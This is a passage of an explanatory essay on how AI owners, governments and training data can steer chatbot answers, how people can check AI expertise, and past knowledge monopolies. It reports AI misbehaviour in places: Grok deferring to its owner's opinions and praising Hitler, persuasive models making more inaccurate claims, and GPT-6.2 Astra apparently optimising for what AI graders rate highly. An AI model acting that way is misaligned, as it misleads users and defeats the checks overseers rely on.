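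*The New York Times* later tested how xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt had affected its answers. Its reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under each of several old prompts. One question, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt from May 2025, Grok declined to answer. In June, after Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the prompt from 6 July, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

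The new instructions did not sound extreme. According to Fortune (2025), xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that it could substantiate. Within days, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness, but restored it on 15 July.

By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the *Times*, quoted in FlowingData (2025). A few sentences of instructions could change Grok's answers a lot, but not always in the direction Musk wanted.

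xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This comparison is strong evidence that the slant came from the system prompt. Outsiders could make it because xAI publishes its prompts, although Business Today (2025) noted that nobody outside the company knew whether it had made other changes in private.

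Grok 4, released the same month, sometimes deferred to its owner without being instructed to. When users asked what it thought, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the topic. According to an xAI explanation quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but was made by xAI, so it tried to align itself with the company. xAI then told Grok to rely on its own analysis and published the change.

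### Voting advice and the choice of sources

In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in 479 US races. It asked each question three times, let the models search the web, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 952 of the 1,038 answers in which it named a major-party candidate (92%), while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97%). Each model also refused to choose in more than 300 answers.

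Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, while GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones, so local opinion did not explain the choices. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action for 23%.

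Grok's searches seem to have mattered a great deal. When the researchers turned off search and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Because the test made both changes at once, it can't isolate the effect of the sources. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) also reports that the researchers found extra hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests.

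None of this establishes that either company wanted its model to favour a party, because a model that learns from one-sided text, or searches with one-sided terms, could behave the same way. OpenAI objected that the test used its interface for software developers, and that ChatGPT itself refuses to say whom to vote for. The Grok app refused too. But *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Parikh got both apps to recommend candidates with simple prompts, and that their choices largely matched the earlier results. The refusals seem to leave the model's preference in place, and it could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

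### Grokipedia

On 27 October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk had called Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and offered Grokipedia as a more neutral alternative.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked four AI models to rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 30% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia was especially favourable to politicians on the economic right, while Wikipedia favoured socially liberal ones. Grok, one of the four models, also rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though by the smallest margin.

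Koch and Posztos (2026) tested whether the slant served Musk's politics in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, using a program that estimates from each sentence whether its author supports conservatives or liberals. For example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law restricting abortion, while Grokipedia introduces the same fact with the words "A longstanding pro-life advocate". In February 2026, Grokipedia's biographies read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, but for only 53% of 590 Democrats.

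Once each politician's voting record in Congress is taken into account, this no longer looks like favouritism towards Republicans. In both encyclopedias, politicians with more conservative voting records had more conservative-sounding biographies, but the effect was about twice as strong in Grokipedia. Its biographies made the most liberal politicians sound further left and the most conservative sound further right. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The program that rated the biographies can't always distinguish an author who shares a view from one who describes it, so some of the difference may only reflect fuller descriptions of the politicians' views.

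They also compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races where it had not. The first group's biographies leaned very slightly further right, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The samples are too small to rule out modest favouritism. Still, an owner with strong political views and full control of an encyclopedia doesn't seem to have used it to help particular candidates.

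Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, and in the site's first months Grok typically accepted or rejected them within three minutes. On 24 April 2026 the decisions stopped without announcement. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found no decision from the previous three months. Even SpaceX's share offering in June was missing from the company's page. The edit log was also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, it listed many accepted edits as rejected, including some that were still in the articles. Монахова, in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, reports that Grok has since begun updating some pages again.

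The freeze looks more like neglect than steering, but Grokipedia's readers depend on xAI both to correct an article and to keep an honest record of the correction. On Wikipedia, anyone can see who changed a sentence and argue about the change. Grokipedia's mistakes can also spread to other AI systems' answers. DiResta and Robertson cite a count of about 356,000 references to Grokipedia in those answers by March 2026, compared with roughly 25 million to Wikipedia.

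### State media in the training data

Governments can regulate chatbots directly. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the model's answers closely matched the government's political preferences. But it is unclear how much the rules contributed, because a model trained on Chinese newspapers might lean the same way without the rules.

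In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this second kind of influence in models that Chinese law doesn't govern. They began with about 190 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. More than 3.1 million of them, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of them.

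The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving extra training to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to China's government than the original did almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

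Because nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can repeat that experiment on those companies' commercial models, Waight and colleagues asked the models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, reading unlabelled translations, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that had nothing to do with China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. Anthropic's Claude models showed the same pattern when an AI judge compared the answers.

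Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, the models' answers in the local language also tended to portray governments more favorably where the press was less free. This last result is only a correlation, but together the studies are good evidence that governments already influence foreign chatbots, probably unintentionally.

The effect should be greatest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Developers can remove some of this material, as the makers of the multilingual model in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did with Russian state propaganda. They argued that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some topics, which leaves a misleading impression of agreement. Filtering also steers the model, since the developer decides whose text to leave out,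 but leaving the text in would preserve a selection that a government has already made.

The US government has tried to influence AI models through its purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That December, the White House budget office told agencies to write the standards into their contracts. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to the public. But a company that wants federal business has a reason to keep its models from giving answers that officials dislike, and it may not want to maintain a separate model for the public.

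### Whether slanted answers change people's minds

Steering matters more if people believe what AI systems tell them. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test so far, with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model the researchers had told to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The positions covered 707 issues, ranging from health care to immigration. Conversations typically lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

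Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. An initial shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four, which is still a lot for one short conversation.

The experiments also compared different ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
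| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

Picking the best of its drafts made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A political campaign or a foreign government could therefore build a persuasive model without owning a leading AI company.

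Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims made using that combination would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

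The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on how many relevant claims a model made, and a model apparently made more mistakes when it made many of them. A company that wanted to steer opinion could therefore rely on true facts that all supported the same view, and fact-checkers would find nothing to correct.

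Skilled people may not be able to match AI at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

In all these experiments, the model openly argued for a position. A slanted assistant can also influence people who only want help with a task. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant's slant affected what those people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

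In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon doubts that such effects will swing elections, since voters have other things to do and tend to discount messages from sources they distrust. A Pew survey in October 2026 found that only 8% of Americans used chatbots for information about the election. This is a good argument against expecting sudden changes in how people vote, but a weaker one against expecting slow changes on subjects where people have no firm opinion, such as what a foreign government is like or what a legal term means.

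### Judges who ask a chatbot

Judge Newsom proposed consulting language models in a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Dictionaries did not settle the question, so it was reasonable to suggest asking a system that has learned from an enormous amount of ordinary English. But the answer determines who pays, and whoever trained the model has some influence over that answer.

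If one judge relies on a poor AI answer, the damage is usually limited, because the losing side can appeal and other judges may read the same word differently. In the United States, disagreement between appeals courts is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case. Schneier on Security accepts that independent judges may choose their own AI tools, but warns against one big technology company's product becoming dominant in the courts.

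Suppose 60% of English speakers would call the trampoline landscaping and 40% would not. Judges who relied on their own sense of the word would disagree, and lawyers could see that the question was open. If every judge asked the same model and it always gave the majority's answer, all the courts would agree. People with similar contracts would get similar rulings, which is a benefit. But the agreement would look like independent confirmation even though it came from one source, and an appeals judge who asked the same model would probably repeat any mistake the trial judge had made.

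The company could also change a word's accepted meaning by updating its model, perhaps while it was a party to a lawsuit about that word. A judge may have no duty to disclose that they consulted a chatbot, so the losing side might not know there was an answer to challenge. Courts could reduce these risks by requiring judges to disclose the model, its version and the exact question, and to try more than one model and more than one wording.

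### What makes steering difficult

Grok's history suggests that crude steering fails quickly. Users noticed the strange answers, journalists tested the old prompts, and xAI had to apologise. Rival chatbots gave different answers to the same questions. Grok's answers about the Minneapolis shooting in January 2026 also contradicted Musk, after months of attempts to make it more agreeable to him. Owners can't easily predict what else will change when they change one instruction.

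But most known cases came to light because somebody noticed them, and a small, steady slant is much harder to notice. Suppose a chatbot favours one party on 55% of evenly balanced questions. Someone who asks ten questions has almost no chance of noticing. A researcher would need to ask nearly 800 questions to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the slant at the usual standard of statistical significance.

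Comparing rival models also reveals a slant only if the models don't share it. Waight and colleagues found the same slant in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so a Chinese speaker who checked one against the other would have seen them agree. Asking again in English would have revealed more, but few people would think to do it. Companies could remove the difference between languages, for example by translating every question into English first, but Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the influence without removing it.

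### What the companies promise

Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks it to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency as well as honesty and transparency. Its models are meant to serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

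Anthropic uses its constitution in training, so the document has some effect on how Claude behaves. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) provides unusual evidence of this, recording that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested. Those restrictions held against a powerful customer, but this doesn't show whether Claude would also resist Anthropic, which can retrain it.

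Each company mostly enforces its own promises. It writes the document, decides whether its models comply, and can amend the text, as OpenAI did in October. Employees, journalists and customers can complain if a model's behavior doesn't match the document. Their complaints are more likely to succeed when the company has published its promises, but outsiders can't inspect the training.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

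The US government had become worried about Anthropic's influence over Claude. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. His department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

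Anthropic challenged the decision, but on 25 September the appeals court ruled against the company two to one. The relevant law covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" the government's information technology. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. This had left the Department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". The court also held that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

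The Department's complaint resembles Pettit's account of domination because it concerned what Anthropic could do to a system the military relied on, whether or not Anthropic ever did it. Ordinary users depend on AI companies in the same way, but they can't demand different terms or order a replacement within 180 days.

Giving the Department what it wanted would have moved this power to the government. Officials could then have used Claude for anything the law allowed, including surveillance that Anthropic considers wrong. People who fear an overbearing company may prefer government control, since voters can at least remove a government, while those more worried about government overreach will be glad that a supplier can say no.

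Critics worry that the ruling lets officials punish suppliers who do. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain where they stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

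## Whether people can check systems that know more than they do

A court or a defence ministry that doubts an AI system can call in specialists, but then it has to decide which specialists to believe. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders how someone can tell a real doctor from a person pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other. The novice can't settle the matter personally, because they have no opinion on the subject or don't trust the one they have. Goldman thinks five kinds of evidence can still justify a choice:

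- the experts' arguments, including how well each answers the other
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including degrees and licences
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

### Goldman's evidence when the expert is an AI system

When two experts disagree, a novice usually can't tell whose premises are true, but may notice that only one expert answers every objection. Goldman counts this as a sign of expertise, but an unreliable one, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. It is even less reliable for language models. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models argued persuasively for whichever side the researchers assigned.

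Agreement is useful only under a condition that Goldman derives from probability theory. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. A second expert's agreement adds something only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose one AI system is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a second system gives the same answer:

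| Second system | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that their shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent mistakes | 90% | 10% | 98.8% |
| Shares many of the first system's mistakes | 95% | 60% | 93.4% |
| Copies the first system | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Models that learned from much the same text probably belong somewhere between the first row and the last, and users can't tell where.

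An AI system's scores on standard tests are the nearest thing it has to a professional qualification, but they can mislead an employer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities.

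A source's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Anyone can learn that Elon Musk's company makes Grok and be careful when asking it about Musk. But most leading chatbots come from companies with something to sell, so knowing about these interests seldom helps a user choose between them.

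That leaves track records, which Goldman considers possibly the best evidence a novice can have. He argues that novices can judge some of an expert's past answers without expertise, because a question that is hard at one time can be easy at another. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Novices can therefore assess an AI system's record on questions that eventually become easy to check, though many questions never do.

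| How people can check an answer | Example | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | A formal mathematical proof | Whether the formal statement says what they mean |
| Against later events | A forecast | Whether new questions resemble the old ones |
| Against expert opinion | A choice between research proposals | Whether the experts are right |
| By no agreed test | A moral question | Which starting points to accept |

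### Proofs that a program can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. The proof would fill 340,000 pages at 50 lines to a page, so nobody could check it by reading.

The proof's 17 million lines are in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so mathematicians can accept the result without trusting Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic.

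The day after the release, the people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code with the same result. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, which helps because Lean itself had recently contained a bug that undermined its guarantee. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran those checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but anyone who distrusts Claude Code can repeat the checks without it.

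A checker can't tell whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement is false in Lean because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempt to prove it. Accidentally writing a statement weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because an AI system may prove it and every checker will correctly approve the proof.

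*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared. Experts had vetted the version in Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

Other results are less secure. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. The Xena blog reports that the code for about 38 of those 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked some of the most important ones.

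Even a perfect check shows only that a theorem is true. The certificate for the Riemann proof doesn't explain the new ideas in it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to mathematicians explaining them.

### Forecasts that events will score

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. In summer 2026, the ten professionals led the ten bots by 0.26 points per question, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). That lead is far too small to rule out chance, and is down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, professionals still took the top four places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

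These results have changed at least one expert's mind. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville judged that AI forecasters were close to the top human level. De Neufville works with a company that makes such forecasters, but readers can check the scores themselves.

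Someone who knows nothing about elections or interest rates can judge a forecaster by its track record, but the record needs to be long. If one forecaster is right 90% of the time and another 70%, the weaker one will do at least as well on a set of ten questions about 19% of the time. Few people will record enough of a chatbot's forecasts and their outcomes to tell whether it is good or mediocre, so people depend on organisations such as Metaculus to do it.

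AI companies also replace their models quickly, so a model's record goes out of date in a way that a human forecaster's doesn't. When Metaculus published its summer results on 1 December, OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had no record from that season. And a record on questions settled within months can't establish that a system is good at predicting what a pension reform will do in 30 years.

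### Research proposals, where experts are the test

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge research proposals. It can take years to find out whether a proposal was worth funding, and nobody learns what the rejected proposals would have discovered, so the paper uses experienced researchers' opinions as the standard. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals that an AI model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

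The test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who was strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The models have to predict which one the researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 predicted 60% correctly, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Fable 5 scored 48% when set to reason less before answering.

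Because the test measures agreement, a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever it corrected them. But that probably doesn't explain such low scores. If the researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time, so a flawless model would score about 87%. For a flawless model to score only 60%, the preferences it had to match would have to be wrong 40% of the time. That would mean the researchers made many of the same mistakes, which the test can't detect.

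The models also failed a check that doesn't depend on who is right. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals, which has no bearing on their merits, could change a model's confidence in its choice by up to 25 percentage points.

The human standard is not very reliable either. Before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so most pairs had no reliable expert verdict to compare with an AI's. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that they or the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion.

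### Moral questions, where there is no agreed test

Adelstein argues that AI systems could become better than people at moral philosophy. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for philosophy, yet they worked out that some once-respected philosophical theories were false. Perhaps this ability comes with general intelligence, in which case more intelligent systems would have more of it. Developers could also train systems for it directly. Philosophy needs few experiments, so progress might be fast.

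Adelstein's plan to have philosophers grade AI systems depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. It often is, but people can recognise good philosophy and still reject its conclusions, so a high grade for reasoning doesn't show that the conclusion is right. Adelstein admits that careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, leaving them wrong if the system started from the wrong intuitions.

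Carl Shulman's plan of trusting whichever system does best on checkable questions has a similar gap. Two systems could have identical records in mathematics, physics and forecasting, while one gives a fish's pain the same weight as equal pain in a person and the other gives it a hundredth of that weight. No proof or forecast would show which weight is right, and the systems could recommend very different policies.

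Adelstein also suggests looking for conclusions that different AI systems share. By Goldman's condition, agreement is evidence for a moral claim only if the systems are more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. Systems that learned their intuitions from the same human writing might agree even when the claim is false. The suggestion is more promising for systems that reason in very different ways, but someone would still have to show that their starting points were independent.

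Adelstein could reply that human moral judgment has no external test either. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that people's present values are correct, but it doesn't give people a reason to defer to an AI system, because the system's moral judgment also lacks such a test.

People can still check parts of a moral argument. If an AI system argues against eating fish, biologists can investigate whether fish feel pain, and readers can ask whether the system applies the same principle to insects. A reader may then accept the conclusion because the argument is convincing, without deferring to anyone. This is probably the best way to use AI in ethics. However, a system that can argue persuasively for either side could also convince people of a false conclusion.

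### How far a good record carries

A strong record on questions people can check is a good reason to defer on similar questions, and preemption may be sensible there. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of question. For example, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wants. Astra is also one of the two models that led Epoch's index but fell short of its standard for an employee.

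Even within research, models can outperform experts at one skill but not at another. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models fixed problems and scored how efficiently they designed experiments to solve them. The best model needed less than half as much computing as the best human experts to do equally well. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared the newest models with a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies than the scientist's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

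Success in one area can still be a reason to expect success in another. De Neufville had doubted that language models could produce the insights that forecasting requires, but took their solutions to open mathematical problems as evidence that they could. The forecasting scores have so far supported that inference. Nobody could have known from the mathematics alone how good the forecasts would be, so the scores were still needed.

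Many practical questions combine calculations, forecasts and value judgments. Suppose a town asks an AI system whether to build a flood barrier. Engineers can check the calculation of how much water the barrier would hold back, and people can compare the forecast of how high the river will rise with later floods. The choice between protecting 200 houses and preserving a salt marsh depends on what the residents value. If the system gives only a single recommendation, residents may trust its view of the marsh more than they should because its calculations have been so reliable. The town would do better to ask for the calculation, the forecast and the value judgment separately.

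One objection is that people already trust experts across such gaps. Patients trust a surgeon's advice about whether an operation is worthwhile, although at most they have evidence of how well the surgeon operates. Goldman defends some trust of this kind, arguing that once novices have verified a few experts, they can reasonably trust the people those experts train and vouch for. Requiring a complete record on every question would rule out relying on most human experts as well as on AI.

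But people have long experience of which human skills go together. Someone who can prove a deep theorem can usually also understand a colleague's request, and GPT-6.2 Astra shows that people can be wrong to expect the same of an AI system. Human experts' minds are also roughly comparable to those of their overseers, which Rost thinks would not be true of a superintelligent system. And people sometimes trust human experts too much. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, whose research cast serious doubt on the expertise of mental health professionals, despite their many credentials.

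### AI systems that check one another

Another AI system may be able to check work that people can't follow. This works best when people have independent grounds for trusting the checker, as they do with the programs that verified the Riemann proof. It works less well for judgments. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Ho, Liu and colleagues tested whether 12 leading models could tell sound research proposals from flawed ones, and found a persistent bias towards optimism. When several models share such a bias, a second or third model will often repeat the first one's mistake.

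A system may also learn to please its checker. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Adding more systems doesn't necessarily help. When Metaculus combined all 274 bots, the team trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question, while a team of the ten best bots nearly matched them. Metaculus could identify the best bots by scoring their forecasts against what happened, but nobody can select moral advisers that way.

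AI checkers are more useful as critics than as judges, because people can often confirm a specific mistake that they would never have found themselves. OpenAI has withdrawn three of its October papers because of a sign error, which is hard to spot in a long argument but much easier to verify once someone points to the line. A user who asks a rival model for the weakest step in an argument can examine that step, instead of having to trust another verdict on whether the argument is sound. In ethics, a critic can expose a false factual claim or an inconsistently applied principle, but it can't show which consistent set of values people should adopt.

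## Whether concentrated control over knowledge could be reversed

Finding a mistake in an AI system's answers does little good if whoever controls the system can ignore it. The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis studied earlier groups that held this kind of power. In *Minerva's Owl* (1947), he argued that a "monopoly of knowledge" grows out of the means people use to record and spread knowledge.

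In ancient Mesopotamia, scribes wrote on clay in a complicated script that took long training to learn, so knowledge stayed with the temples and their priests. The Phoenicians, a trading people at the edge of that world, improved a much simpler alphabet, which the Greeks then adopted. Innis thought this pattern recurs. In his account, the group that masters a medium becomes rigid and loses touch with ordinary speech, until a new technique arrives from a region the group doesn't control. He covered about five thousand years in a single lecture and gave examples without testing the pattern, so it is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a law.

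### Three monopolies and what ended them

The medieval Church controlled most learning in western Europe through parchment and Latin. According to Innis, its monopoly grew after the Muslim conquests cut off supplies of papyrus from Egypt. Monasteries copied books onto parchment, which was durable but expensive, and preferred scripture and the Church Fathers to the Greek and Roman classics.

Paper weakened this control before printing did. By the end of the fourteenth century, paper cost a sixth as much as parchment in Italy, and writing had spread beyond the monasteries and into the languages people spoke. The Church resisted, with Pope Innocent III writing in 1199 against explaining the mysteries of the faith "to all men in all places". It also established the Inquisition and suppressed the Waldensians, who had translated the New Testament.

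Printing made suppression much harder, and Luther's pamphlets spread the Reformation across Germany in the sixteenth century. By then the monopoly had lasted about eight hundred years, though it was never complete. A Strasbourg printer had published a German Bible in 1466, before Luther was born.

France suppressed printing, but scholars left for Geneva and Holland, and smugglers brought in foreign books. The French state also undermined its own censorship. It wanted income, so it promoted paper production and exports while restricting printing at home, which gave foreign presses cheap paper.

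Trofim Lysenko's hold on Soviet biology was shorter and more violent. He was an agronomist who denied that genes exist and promised huge harvests from "retraining" plants. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how Stalin approved a conference in August 1948 that effectively banned genetics. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended it. That autumn, universities dismissed 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, and officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains.

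Stalin's support sustained the ban, as did fear of the police. The authorities had already shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 members in the 1930s, and the leading geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, had starved to death in prison. Lysenko kept his influence despite bad results. After a famine killed about two million people in the late 1940s, Stalin needed someone to blame and a promise of better harvests, and Lysenko offered both.

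Genetics survived in places Lysenko didn't control. Biologists abroad discovered DNA's double helix, which made his ideas look absurd even to non-biologists. Some Soviet plant breeders kept using genetic methods while pretending to follow Lysenko's. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, demanded an end to his dominance, and physics institutes soon opened genetics laboratories. But Khrushchev protected Lysenko until the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964. The ban on genetics had lasted 16 years, and a tacit ban on criticising Lysenko continued for another 20.

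A monopoly can also arise without violence. Innis notes that in nineteenth-century Britain, taxes on paper and advertising favoured *The Times*, which dominated the press until the middle of the century. Parliament had removed these taxes by 1861, and the number of newspapers then grew rapidly.

The French, Soviet and British monopolies on knowledge each ended because the controller couldn't reach certain people or couldn't do without them. The French king couldn't reach printers in Geneva, Stalin's successors could hardly arrest the physicists who built their bombs, and the British government answered to people who wanted cheaper newspapers.

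### How AI could remove those endings
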